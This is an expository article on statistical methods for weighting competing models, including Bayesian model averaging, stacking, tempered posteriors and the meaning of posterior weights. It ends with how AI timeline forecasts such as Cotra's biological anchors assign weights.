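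A fixed learning rate only delays the problem. With $\lambda = 0.1$, one of the two tied coin models has more than 99% of the weight in about 26% of runs with 10,000 tosses, compared with 91% when $\lambda = 1$. After a million tosses, the figure is back to 91%. To keep tied models near their prior weights indefinitely, the learning rate would have to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of observations $n$ grows.

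Grünwald and van Ommen developed tempering for a different failure, the regressions in which Bayes' rule moved the weight to ever more complex polynomials. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses the learning rate from the data by going through the observations in order and scoring each candidate rate by how well models drawn at random from the posterior at that rate predict the next observation. In an example with 100 data points, it chose a rate of about 0.4 and recovered the flat curve well, while Bayes' rule overfitted. Treating the learning rate as another unknown to estimate by Bayes' rule did not work nearly as well. Grünwald and van Ommen caution that their example shows what can happen in principle, and that further study is needed to learn whether real data often behave this way.

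When a listed model is true, tempering wastes evidence. At a rate of 0.4, it takes 2.5 times as many observations to reach the same expected log odds. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, 60 heads in 100 tosses would give the true model 96% of the weight instead of 99.97%, a loss similar to BayesBag's. SafeBayes can avoid most of this loss by choosing a rate near 1 when the model fits, and in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments it did almost as well as Bayes' rule when the model was correct. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, likewise describe a rate of 1 as optimal for a correct model, but note that lower rates can help with a wrong one in small to moderate samples.

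Recent work has not settled how to choose the learning rate. Wu and Martin (2023) compared several methods and found that none handled severe misspecification in every case, according to the summary in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026). Another proposal is to pick the rate at which data simulated from the fitted model look most like the real data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) reports that this check cannot distinguish between rates in a standard normal regression with known noise. A single rate may also be inadequate, since it cannot in general correct the uncertainty about every parameter at once (Jewson 2026, *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*). Most of this research concerns parameters within one model, so it gives only indirect guidance on weights for rival models.

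Even a well-chosen tempering rate usually doesn't change which hypotheses the posterior ends up favoring. *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) finds that when tempered and ordinary posteriors converge, they converge on the same hypotheses, even if every hypothesis is wrong. BayesBag also moves its weight to the closest model once the gap is clear. In the earlier example of a fair coin with models at 0.4 and 0.7, both remedies would eventually forecast heads at about 40%, whereas stacking would find the better blend of the two models.

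## Whether combined models predict better than posterior-weighted ones

Unlike Bayes' rule, stacking chooses weights by how well the blended forecast predicts held-out observations. For the fair coin with models at 0.4 and 0.7, it weights them two to one, so the blend forecasts 50%. But stacking beats BMA only if some blend is clearly better than the best single model and there is enough data to find that blend. In the published comparisons, each of these conditions sometimes fails.

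### How stacking sets the weights

David Wolpert introduced stacking in 1992 for point predictions, such as a single best estimate of tomorrow's temperature. Yao and colleagues extended it to whole predictive distributions. The calculation has three steps:

1. Leave out one observation, fit every model to the rest, and record the probability that each model gives to the missing observation.
2. Put the observation back and repeat with the next one, until every observation has had its turn.
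3. Find the non-negative weights, summing to one, that give the blend the highest total log score on the left-out observations.

In symbols, with $y_{-i}$ for all the observations except $y_i$, the stacking weights are

$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_{w} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k)$$

The inner sum is the blend's probability for one observation, as in the formula for Minka's blends.

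The first step stops a flexible model from being scored on the same data used to fit it. If eight of ten days were wet, the rain model with an unknown constant chance of rain, fitted to all ten days, gives a wet day a probability of 75% and a dry day 25%. When one day is left out of the fit, the probability of that day's outcome falls to 73% if it was wet and 18% if it was dry.

Refitting every model once per observation can take a long time. *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* (2026) describes one alternative, which is to leave out larger groups of observations together. Yao and colleagues fit each model only once and reweight the results to approximate leaving out each observation.

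For a blend of models with fixed weights, the average score on left-out observations approaches the expected score on new data as the sample grows. Le and Clarke (2016) proved this in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* for log loss, squared error and absolute error, assuming that a true process exists. With log scores, stacking therefore converges to the blend with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, whereas BMA converges to the single model with the smallest divergence.

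BMA and stacking agree if the forecaster believes one listed model is true and accepts the priors. Yao points out that such a forecaster should expect new data to follow BMA's forecast. Under those assumptions, BMA's weights have the best expected log score. Stacking instead chooses the weights that score best on left-out data.

The rain example shows how much data this takes. The true chance of rain is 70%. One model always forecasts 60% and the other 90%. The table gives the expected loss on the next day, averaged over possible samples. The last column applies Bayes' rule to blends of the two models, starting with every blend equally plausible.

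| Days observed | BMA | Stacking | Equal weights | Bayes' rule over blends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.037 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.0005 | 0.006 | 0.0005 |

After ten days stacking does worst. It puts all the weight on the 60% model if six or fewer days were wet, and all of it on the 90% model if nine or more were, which together cover half of all ten-day samples. By 100 days stacking predicts much better than BMA, whose loss hardly falls with more data.

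### Clarke's four scenarios

*Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking When Model Approximation Error Cannot be Ignored* (Clarke, 2003) tested both methods on regressions where the true process was sometimes among the candidate models and sometimes not. There were eleven possible predictors and three candidate models, which used predictors 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. Clarke kept these models fixed and changed the process that generated the data. Each data set had 100 observations, and every predictor in the true process had a coefficient of 1.

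The table gives the risk, which is the average squared error in the estimated coefficients. The last column is for choosing the model with the highest posterior weight.

| Scenario | Predictors in the true process | BMA | Stacking | Single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.03 | 0.043 | 0.03 |
| B | 1, 2, 4, 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| C | 1, 2, 4, 10 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| D | 1, 2, 10, 11 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

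In scenario A, the first model is true, and BMA performs slightly better than stacking. In B and C, the other models contain real predictors that the first one lacks, so a blend can recover part of what is missing. Stacking has lower risk in both scenarios, by 0.11 in B and 0.18 in C.

In D the two missing predictors appear in no model. The second and third models add nothing to the first, but stacking still has to estimate weights for them. Clarke's explanation is that the missing predictors then behave like extra noise, which BMA handles well.

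BMA's risk is almost the same in B, C and D. In all three, the first model omits two of the real predictors and includes an irrelevant one, and BMA depends mainly on how close the nearest model is to the truth. Stacking also depends on where the truth lies relative to the other models.

Clarke describes this as a trade-off between noise and bias. BMA tends to predict better when the list's systematic error is small compared with the noise, and stacking when it is large. The direction of the error also matters. In further examples whose lists contained every subset of a set of predictors, BMA did better when the listed models could partly imitate the missing term, and stacking seemed to do better when they could not. The missing terms that favoured stacking included some that change much more steeply than anything on the list, such as a polynomial two or more degrees higher.

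Clarke could not give a general rule for recognizing such terms in advance, and thought that even a small error in the wrong direction might be enough to make BMA predict worse than stacking. The examples also use uncorrelated predictors with similar variances, which real data seldom have, but they still illustrate the risks of each method. In this table, stacking does worse than BMA by 0.013 when the true model is listed and by 0.03 when no blend can help, and it does better by several times as much in the two cases in between.

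### Bayes' rule applied to blends of trees

Monteith and colleagues tested the remedy that Minka had proposed. They trained ten decision trees on random samples, as in bagging, and built every blend that gives each tree a raw weight of 1, 2 or 3, for a total of $3^{10}$, or 59,049, blends. They gave the blends equal prior weight, then updated those weights by Bayes' rule, using the same error-rate likelihood that BMA applied to single trees.

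They ran the methods on 50 databases, including the 26 from Domingos's study. The first column of figures below gives each method's mean accuracy. The other two give its lead over BMA in percentage points, first on all the databases and then without yeast and cmc.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Lead over BMA | Lead without yeast and cmc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule over blends | 83.93% | 2.29 | 1.55 |
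| Boosting | 83.62% | 1.98 | 1.36 |
| Bagging | 82.79% | 1.15 | 0.36 |
| Single tree | 82.37% | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| BMA | 81.64% | | |

BMA trails bagging by 28.8 points on the yeast database and 11.7 on cmc. These two databases account for about 70% of BMA's total gap to bagging. On the other 48, BMA is on average about a third of a point behind bagging and level with a single tree.

On the yeast data, BMA got 31.2% of the cases right, while an ordinary single tree got 56.0%. Putting all the weight on one of the ten trees is unlikely to explain this result, because BMA should then have scored about as well as that tree. A fault in the calculation seems more likely, though Monteith and colleagues do not discuss one.

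The evidence that BMA does worse than bagging is therefore weaker than the averages suggest. Bagging was more accurate on 23 databases, BMA on nine, and they tied on 18. (One database appears twice, as bupa and as liver-disorders, with identical results.)

The advantage of blends over BMA holds up better. Two-thirds of it remains without the yeast and cmc databases, and Monteith and colleagues found it statistically significant in a test that used only the methods' rank on each database, so that one very large gap counted no more than any other win. The blends' lead over bagging fell just short of significance in the same test, and their lead over boosting was far from significant. About half of the lead over bagging comes from two other databases, autos and lenses. A second version, which searched for good blends by random sampling, reached 84.02%, and its lead over bagging just reached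 significance.

Monteith and colleagues also built a test in which choosing one model was the right strategy. They used a small neural network whose layers each divide the input space into tiles, and treated the layers as separate models. The boundary between the two possible outputs ran exactly along the edge of one layer's tiles, so only that layer could reproduce the truth. BMA's error was 0.006, compared with 0.071 for bagging. On a bumpy surface that no single layer matched, BMA's error was 0.270 and bagging's was 0.109. Minka's account predicts this pattern, although a Bayesian method that fitted all the layers jointly beat both BMA and bagging on each test, with errors of 0.002 and 0.018.

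### Eight wrong models of one quantity

A simulation by Yao and colleagues isolates the effect of the weights, because its models have no parameters to fit. The data come from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The eight candidate models are normal distributions with the same standard deviation, but their means are the whole numbers from 1 to 8, so all are wrong.

The closest candidate has a mean of 3. Its KL divergence from the truth is $0.4^2/2$, or 0.08 nats per observation, and BMA moves to it quickly. After 46 observations, the expected log odds against the next-best candidate, with a mean of 4, correspond to odds of 99 to 1. The best blend puts about 62% of the weight on the candidate at 3 and 38% on the one at 4, and loses about 0.011 nats per observation. Over 1,000 new observations, the expected losses are about 80 nats for BMA's eventual forecast and 11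 for the best blend.

Yao and colleagues repeated the simulation 500 times and scored each forecast on 200 new observations. Stacking had a better average log score than BMA except when the sample was extremely small.

They then fixed the sample at 15 observations and added more copies of the candidate at 4. BMA's forecasts got worse because each copy received its own share of the prior weight. If the 15 observations average 3.4, BMA gives the candidate at 3 about 82% of the weight. With ten copies of the candidate at 4 instead of one, that falls to 31% on the same data. Stacking's forecast does not change, because the copies add no new blends. An analyst using BMA can avoid the problem by giving similar models smaller prior weights, but has to decide which models count as similar.

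In another of their simulations, the true process was a regression on 15 weak predictors. When each candidate model contained only one predictor, stacking did best at sample sizes from 5 to 200. A second set of candidates used the first predictor, the first two, and so on up to all 15, so it included the true model. With large samples, nearly every method put its weight on the true model, but BMA did not, which Yao and colleagues attribute to the priors for the coefficients. BMA's advantage in Clarke's scenario A therefore depends on reasonable priors as well as on having the true model on the list.

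*Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation* (2026) also found in a simulation that stacking loses little when the true model is missing. It stacked forecasts of three quantities that varied over space and time, and the typical error was close to the true model's whether or not that model was among the candidates. The test was mild, because when the true model was left out, the nine candidates still belonged to the same family as it. The simulation also doesn't show how BMA would have done on the same data.

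### When spreading the weight does not help

Stacking does not always predict better than BMA on real data. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (Bhide, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on models written by a language model. The language model received a text description of each forecasting problem and produced 250 candidate statistical programs. Bhide and colleagues discarded duplicates and programs that failed to run, then fitted the rest to the data.

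The three tasks were to predict expected annual losses in US counties from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires. Each task used 20 counties for fitting the models and setting the weights, and ten for testing. The table shows the largest weights and the log scores on the test counties. Higher (less negative) log scores are better.

| Task | Top weight, BMA | Top weights, stacking | Score, BMA | Score, stacking |
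|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

BMA put at least 99.8% of the weight on one program in every task. Stacking divided the weight between two or three, even though this version included a penalty for moving away from BMA's weights. The two methods' scores were almost identical, with stacking slightly worse on hurricanes, slightly better on wildfires and equal to three decimal places on floods.

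Stacking probably didn't improve the flood forecasts because the two programs it weighted most made nearly the same predictions. Both methods gave most of their weight to the same program, but stacking gave 41% to another. If that second program's forecasts had been noticeably different, the blend's score would almost certainly have changed. The hurricane result shows even more clearly how little the choice of weights can matter, because stacking gave practically nothing to the program that BMA had favoured and still scored about the same.

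Bhide and colleagues conclude that the methods differ mainly in how they represent uncertainty about the models, not in how well they predict. They add that their experiments do not show that stacking's weights measure that uncertainty correctly. With only ten test counties per task, the comparison could have missed a modest advantage for either method.

Combining models improves predictions most when the models fail on different cases. Yao shows that when models' forecasts differ clearly from case to case, the weight stacking gives a model is roughly the share of cases on which that model fits best, and the guaranteed gain over the best single model grows as those shares become more even. If one model fits best almost everywhere, combining gains little. *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* likewise limits its claim that stacking often beats BMA to situations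 where no single model clearly dominates.

More general theory does not settle which average to use. *Model Averaging Is Asymptotically Better Than Model Selection For Prediction* (Le and Clarke, 2022) covers six averaging methods, including BMA, stacking, bagging and boosting, and gives conditions under which each eventually predicts at least as well as any single model it averages. The theorem does not rank the six methods.

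### Where stacking is weak

Stacking needs past outcomes of the kind the forecaster wants to predict. A rainfall forecaster gets a new one every day. But if engineers disagree about how long a new type of bridge will last, and no bridge of that type has failed yet, they have no outcome to leave out and score predictions against.

The left-out outcomes also have to resemble the future ones. Leaving out one observation from the middle of a sequence lets the models use later observations to predict it. Yao's remedy is to score forecasts of each observation that use only earlier ones. But a model that forecasts well one step ahead may do badly ten steps ahead. The analyst can score ten-step forecasts instead, but the data contain far fewer separate ten-step periods than single steps.

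Small samples also make the weights noisy, as in the ten-day rain example. Yao and colleagues found that their shortcut for avoiding refits becomes unreliable with fewer than about five observations per parameter.

Grünwald and de Heide (2018), in *Invited Discussion*, tried stacking on the flat-curve regression where BMA had gone wrong. With 50 data points and 30 models, stacking still clearly overfitted, though less than BMA. It became comparable to SafeBayes, the method that tempers the likelihood, at around 80 data points, while BMA needed about 120. Many of the simulated data sets produced unusable results, so they kept only those that passed the software's own check, which they acknowledge could have biased the comparison.

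Stacking with log scores shares BMA's weakness in this example, because a good log score does not guarantee a good estimate of the curve. An analyst who cares about squared error can stack point predictions using squared error, but then the weights provide little information about the spread of outcomes.

Stacking weights are also hard to interpret individually. If two models make nearly the same predictions, stacking may give all their joint weight to the one that scored slightly better and drop the other. If the two models are identical, any division of that weight produces the same forecast. A weight of zero therefore does not show that a model is bad. The model with the largest weight may not be the best one to use alone, because it can fit best on most cases and fail disastrously on the rest. For these reasons, Yao advises against discarding models whose stacking weights are small.

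### Equal weights and larger models

Equal weights avoid the noise that comes from estimating weights. *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025) describes them as one of the most consistently successful ways to combine forecasts. In the rain example, they predict better than both BMA and stacking after ten days, because the equal blend's forecast of 75% happens to be close to the truth. Stacking predicts better than equal weights only once it has enough data to estimate the weights well.

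Equal weights work less well when the list includes some very bad models. With the eight candidates in Yao and colleagues' simulation, equal weights would lose about 0.7 nats per observation, roughly nine times as much as BMA in the long run. Half the weight would go to models with means of 5 or more, although the true mean is 3.4. The equal-weighted forecast also changes when someone adds copies of a model, as BMA's does. Equal weights therefore depend on a carefully chosen list.

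Another option, called continuous model expansion, is to replace the separate models with a larger one that includes them as special cases. In the rain example, the larger model could allow any constant chance of rain between 60% and 90%, which amounts to applying Bayes' rule over blends of the original models. This model predicted much better than stacking after ten days and equally well after 1,000. Part of its early advantage comes from the prior, which rules out chances below 60% or above 90% and keeps the forecast away from those limits when there are few data. With a prior that makes every chance from 0 to 100% equally plausible, the expected loss after ten days is 0.038, about the same as stacking's.

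An expanded model can also produce forecasts that no weighted average of the original models can. Le and Clarke's 2016 paper gives the example of two regression models that each use a different one of two unrelated predictors. When the weights must sum to one, stacking gives each model half the weight, which halves the estimated effect of each predictor. A single regression with both predictors includes both effects at full size.

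*To select or not to select* (Riha et al., 2026) compared using the larger of two candidate models with BMA, stacking and two ways of choosing a single model. In its example, the smaller model had no predictors and the larger one had the true structure. With a suitable prior, the larger model could overfit when the true effect was small, but it had the best expected performance over the range of effects considered. Choosing by Bayes factor was especially prone to large losses. The example's setup favours the larger model, because that model was correct.

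The larger model may be hard to write down or slow to fit. The simplest general version is a mixture model, which estimates the weights and the models' parameters together. In one of Yao and colleagues' simulations, with three candidate regressions and at most 50 observations, the mixture took about 30 times as long to run as stacking and predicted worse. They still prefer a well-built larger model where one is feasible, and they recommend stacking for models that people have built separately and cannot easily merge.

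## What a weight can mean when no model is true

A forecaster can give a model a stacking weight without believing that the model is true. A posterior weight is harder to explain, because formally it is the probability that the model is true. Bayes' rule can give a model a posterior weight of 0.99 even when the forecaster is certain that the model is false, and so has a credence (degree of belief) of zero that it is true.

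Vassend (2018), in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, calls this the interpretive problem and shows that giving a positive weight to a model known to be false breaks the axioms of probability. If background knowledge implies that a model is false, its falsehood has probability 1, so the model must have probability 0. No data can raise a prior weight of 0, so obeying the axioms would rule out every model from the start.

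Scientists often use models they know are false. Meteorologists estimate a storm's maximum wind speed from its minimum air pressure using a formula that rests on physically impossible idealizations, so they know in advance that no setting of its parameters is true. Linguists draw family trees in which languages split instantly and then stay separate forever.

### Credence that the model is true

The literal reading works if the list may contain the true process, as with the three dice of known bias. Bayes' rule is then the right way to update the weights, and they should concentrate on the model that generated the data. A forecaster who doubts that the list is complete has to reserve some probability for processes that are not on it.

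In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), Gelman and Shalizi argue that social scientists never meet this condition. They say that most statisticians do not believe their own models and so have a prior credence of 0, not 1, in the whole set. Gelman and Shalizi treat a prior as an assumption that stabilizes estimates and that analysts can test like any other.

### Credence if the list is complete

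Mattei's formal definition includes the assumption that one of the listed models is true. On this reading, a weight of 0.99 on model A is the credence that A is true, supposing that one of the listed models is. Under this supposition, one of the models generated the data, so Bayes' rule is again the right way to update, and it is again appropriate for the weight to concentrate on one model.

The weight does not yet give anyone a credence about the actual world. Write $L$ for the statement that one of the listed models is true. Then

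$$P(A \mid D) = P(A \mid L, D) \times P(L \mid D)$$

The posterior weight is only the first factor on the right. If the second is zero, so is the credence in A.

A zero also makes the first factor hard to define, because the usual formula for a conditional probability then divides zero by zero. Vassend discusses the philosopher Jan Sprenger's solution, which is to interpret the weight as the probability that A would have if one of the listed models were true. Vassend makes this precise by ranking imaginary worlds by their similarity to ours. Pressure and wind speed could have a straight-line relationship in many bizarre worlds, but only the worlds most similar to ours matter.

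Others prefer to report only the odds between models. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, point out that odds do not require the two models' weights to sum to one. They agree that it would be silly to turn odds of a million to one for A over B into a 99.9999% probability that A is true. They attribute the mistake to representing all the possibilities with just two models, and add that models are neither true nor false anyway. Vassend replies that odds of 5 to 1 between two such models need explaining just as much as probabilities do.

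### Credence that the model is the closest or most useful

One false model can still be closer to the truth than the others. Mattei's looser reading treats a weight as the probability that a model is the most useful on the list, and Vassend's "verisimilitude" interpretation treats it as the probability that a model is closest to the truth. Both therefore avoid the contradiction. On either reading, as Mattei warns, a weight near one may mean only that a model is less useless than the rest. *Bayesian Statistical Inference and Approximate Truth*, an earlier draft by Vassend (2016), argues that Bayesian methods can accommodate the idea that one model is closer to the truth than another, but not easily the idea that a model is approximately true in an absolute sense.

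Which model counts as closest to the truth depends on the purpose. Suppose an engineer approximates the curve relating wind speed to pressure with a straight line, to design a structure that can survive storms. The engineer needs to keep the line's largest error small. If wind speed is known to change slowly with pressure, the engineer can rule out very steep lines before seeing any data. If only the smallest error mattered, any line that crossed the true curve would be perfect, and steep lines would be more likely to cross it. The same background knowledge can justify opposite priors, so Vassend concludes that these probabilities depend partly on practical goals.

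Bayes' rule always uses the log score, whatever the models are for. Suppose a river floods in 5% of years. One model puts the chance at 0.1% and another puts it at 12%. The first is closer in percentage points, but its KL divergence from the true distribution is about five times as large, so the weight moves to the second.

Even if KL divergence is the right measure of closeness, a model's weight need not be a sound credence about closeness. If two coin models give heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7, the statement that the 0.4 model is true gives every sequence of tosses a definite probability. The statement that it is the closer model doesn't, because it holds whenever the true chance of heads is below about 55%. Vassend uses this missing likelihood to reject the simple fix of replacing each model with the statement that it is the best one. The verisimilitude interpretation still assigns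 the probability to the model itself, but treats it as a more complex attitude toward the model. This keeps the formula usable but does not show that its output matches the evidence about closeness.

For a coin, we can calculate that evidence directly. We assume independent tosses with a constant chance of heads, start with every chance equally plausible, and update by Bayes' rule. The credence that a model is closer is then the probability that the chance of heads lies on its side of the dividing line.

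| Heads | Models | Posterior weight on the leading model | Credence that it is closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,006 of 10,000 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 99.2% | 55% |
| 35 of 70 | 0.4 and 0.7 | 99.1% | 82% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 0.4 and 0.7 | almost 100% | 99.96% |

The two columns agree only once the data have clearly separated the models. Credences about closeness should also concentrate, but no faster than the data show which model is closer, and they need not concentrate if the models are equally close. In the table, Bayes' rule correctly updates beliefs about the chance of heads, but applying it to the two models gives the wrong credences about closeness.

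This calculation needs a larger model that contains the truth. When nobody can write one down, resampling the data is a rough substitute. BayesBag, which uses resampling, also gave about 55% in the first case.

Vassend accepts that the new interpretations may sometimes require a measure of evidence other than the likelihood and an updating rule other than Bayes', because the standard arguments for Bayes' rule depend on the standard interpretation. Niiniluoto (2021), in *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities*, agrees with the basic intuition behind both interpretations but says the technical details need correction.

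### A share in a blend

On the remaining reading, the weight is only a number used to compute the forecast, not a degree of belief. A forecaster can therefore give two-thirds of the weight to the 60% rain model while being certain that it is false. To update, the forecaster should recalculate which blend predicts best, as stacking does, or apply Bayes' rule to whole blends rather than to the individual models. The weights should settle on the best blend, and should concentrate on one model only if no blend predicts better than it does.

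In *Difficulties with Bayesian model averaging*, Gelman suggests that anyone who wants averaged predictions might do better to minimize predictive error directly. David Hogg defends BMA on predictive grounds in the same exchange, arguing that if a scientist's job is to encode the data as efficiently as possible, Bayesian averaging does it best, whether or not any model is true. His argument fits the guarantee about total log loss, since a lower log loss corresponds to a shorter encoding. But Gelman and Shalizi object that such guarantees cover only data already seen.

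Steel counts BMA's readily interpretable model probabilities as an advantage over weights chosen for their performance, which don't provide them. Treating weights as shares gives up that advantage, but it is real only if one of the belief readings suits the problem.

### The catch-all hypothesis

An obvious repair is to add a catch-all hypothesis, "none of these", to the list. To update it by Bayes' rule, the forecaster needs the probability it gave to the data. With $N$ for the catch-all, this is

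$$p(D \mid N) = \sum_{j \text{ not listed}} p(D \mid M_j)\, p(M_j \mid N)$$

No one can calculate the sum because it covers every unlisted model, including those nobody has thought of. Gelman and Shalizi add that if someone could calculate it, the catch-all would generally change the posterior substantially.

Statisticians argued about this in a discussion published in 1962. In an excerpt reproduced in *G.A. Barnard* (2015), George Barnard objects that probabilities sum to one only over all the possibilities, and that scientists can never list every hypothesis that might explain their data. In a further excerpt, in *G.A. Barnard: The Bayesian "catch-all" factor* (2014), Dennis Lindley answers that he would give the unlisted hypotheses a probability of ε and treat the rest of the distribution as conditional on the remaining 1 − ε. Barnard replied that ε could be anything up to 1, and that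 choosing a letter associated with tiny numbers had "an emotional significance". Lindley did not mind what ε was as long as it was not one. Barnard took this to mean giving up the claim that the probabilities sum to one.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, keep the catch-all but describe it with a set of probability assignments instead of one. To add a new theory, they split the catch-all into that theory and a smaller catch-all, and preserve the ratios among the old hypotheses. If models A and B have odds of 99 to 1 and the catch-all has 30%, a new model might take 10 of those 30 percentage points, and the odds of A to B would stay at 99 to 1. But *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that this proposal loses the usual guarantee of converging on the true hypothesis, and offers a modified version that keeps a form of that guarantee.

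A forecaster without a likelihood for the catch-all can still set its probability by judgement. Suppose that, after seeing the data, the forecaster has a 30% credence that no listed model is adequate for the purpose, and model A has a conditional weight of 0.99. The credence that A is the adequate model is then at most 0.70 × 0.99, or about 0.69, and no conditional weight could raise it above 0.70. It is lower if a near tie has inflated the 0.99.

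The 30% should not stay fixed as data arrive. The weights within the list depend only on how the listed models compare with each other, but the credence in the catch-all also depends on how well they predict overall:

$$\frac{P(N \mid D)}{P(L \mid D)} = \frac{p(D \mid N)}{p(D \mid L)} \times \frac{P(N)}{P(L)}$$

Now $L$ means that some listed model is adequate, and $p(D \mid L)$ is the prior-weighted average of the probabilities the listed models assign to the data. If all of them predict the data badly, this average falls, which should raise the credence in the catch-all.

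The coin example shows how large the effect can be. The list contains the 0.4 model, A, and the 0.7 model, with equal prior weights, and the catch-all has a prior weight of 30%. For the catch-all's likelihood, the table substitutes that of a model in which every chance of heads is equally plausible.

| Data | A's weight within the list | Credence in the catch-all | Overall credence in A |
|---|---|---|---|
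| None yet | 50% | 30% | 35% |
| 400 heads in 1,000 | almost 100% | 3% | 97% |
| 500 heads in 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1 in 25 million |

A's weight within the list is almost the same for both sets of data, although A predicts one well and the other terribly. The stand-in is a guess, but the conclusion does not depend much on it. Even if the stand-in overstated the catch-all's likelihood by a factor of a million, correcting it would still leave the catch-all with about 96% of the weight after 500 heads.

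### Checking models instead of weighting them

Gelman and Shalizi would drop the weights and check each model's fit to the data directly. In a posterior predictive check, the analyst draws parameter values from the posterior, simulates a data set of the same size from each draw, and compares the simulated data with the real data. This can show that a model fits badly without comparing it to another model, as 500 heads in 1,000 tosses did for the 0.4 model.

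Their main example is a study of income and voting in the United States. The first model let states differ in how Republican they were overall, but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs of the survey responses against the fitted curves showed that this was wrong, so they let the effect vary, without ever calculating the probability that either model was true. They then found a much wider gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

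Some Bayesians doubt that a misfit means much by itself. *Evidence and Elimination* (2025) argues that an anomaly counts against a theory only to the extent that alternatives explain it better. Gelman and Shalizi offer a counterexample from physics at the start of the twentieth century, when anomalies such as Mercury's orbit had made it clear that Newtonian physics needed changing, even though neither relativity nor quantum mechanics existed yet. The coin calculation narrows the disagreement, since a rough stand-in for unknown alternatives is enough to make a large misfit count against a theory.

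In *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, Kruschke (2013) accepts the need to check models but sees no need for a formal test without an alternative model. Kruschke simulated 50 points from a curve, fitted a straight line and tested for curvature. The p-value was 0.116, too high to reject the line, but a larger Bayesian model with a term for curvature estimated the curvature at 0.23, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.26. An analyst can also keep changing the test until it gives the desired answer. Kruschke therefore recommends using a visible misfit to build a larger model and estimating that model by Bayes' rule. This defends Bayesian inference but not posterior weights on models, which Kruschke avoids unless well-informed priors put the models on an equal footing.

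Morey and colleagues defend comparing models by their posterior odds. Rival theories in psychology often lead to very different models that fail in different ways, and a list of each model's failures may not show which model is doing better. They would use posterior odds to compare the models, and model checks to judge whether the comparison can support conclusions about the world.

In their rejoinder, Gelman and Shalizi repeat Gelman's earlier objection about priors, which they think makes such odds useless. Their original paper is milder, and they concede in a footnote that posterior model probabilities can help with prediction and with understanding the structure of data, if nobody takes them too seriously.

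Model checking also has gaps. Gelman and Shalizi admit they have no settled rule for deciding when a discrepancy is large enough to matter. Stephen Senn (2013), in *Comment on Gelman and Shalizi*, argues that even if the check on the first voting model had found nothing wrong, the data would still have been compatible with some version of the richer one. An analyst who then treated the simpler model as certainly true would have understated the uncertainty, which is the mistake model averaging was meant to prevent.

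## How AI timeline forecasts assign weights to models

An AI timeline model gives a probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated capability. These models can differ by decades, so several published forecasts average over competing models, or over competing assumptions within one model. Forecasters cannot set the weights by stacking, because a capability arrives only once and there is no series of past arrivals to score the models against. They mostly choose the weights by judgement, though one well-known forecast then updates them by Bayes' rule.

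### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra used six hypotheses that compare the training with quantities from biology, and projected when someone could afford that much computation. All six assume the methods of 2020. Three involve a neural network somewhat larger than the brain and differ in its "horizon", roughly how long the network must work at a task before it gets useful feedback.

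| Hypothesis | Basis for the estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human brain while growing up | 5% |
| Short horizon | Neural network, feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | Network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Neural network, feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | Neural network, feedback after months or years | 15% |
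| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of these | More computation than the evolution hypothesis predicts | 10% |

Cotra set some of these weights by subtraction. She gave 65% to the four hypotheses that needed less compute than the long-horizon hypothesis, and judged that there was an 80% chance that one of those five would work, which left 15% for the long-horizon hypothesis. She put the chance that one of all six would work at 90%, which left 10% for the evolution hypothesis.

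Before choosing the weights, Cotra made a rough Bayesian update. If an affordable amount of computation were enough to train a transformative model, some company would probably have done it already. Cotra removed all the probability below $10^{23}$ operations, about what it had taken to train the game-playing system AlphaStar, and a gradually smaller share between $10^{23}$ and $10^{27}$. The lifetime hypothesis lost about 30% of its probability, the short-horizon one about 10%, and the others less than 5%.

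If evidence rules out 30% of a hypothesis's probability distribution, its marginal likelihood under that hypothesis is 0.7, and Bayes' rule would lower a starting weight of 7% to about 5%. Cotra applied the evidence less formally, calling it almost a factor of two against the lifetime hypothesis, whereas a 30% loss is a factor of about 1.4. Cotra settled on 5% after also considering other evidence.

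Each weight is the probability that the computation required is "distributed roughly as that hypothesis would predict". Cotra counts a hypothesis's prediction as correct if any successful training run uses an amount of computation well within its range, whatever method the researchers use. Cotra could therefore give the genome hypothesis 10% despite thinking it unlikely that researchers would soon find an architecture that behaves like a genome. The weights are credences about how much computation is required, so a forecaster can hold them without believing the biological analogies.

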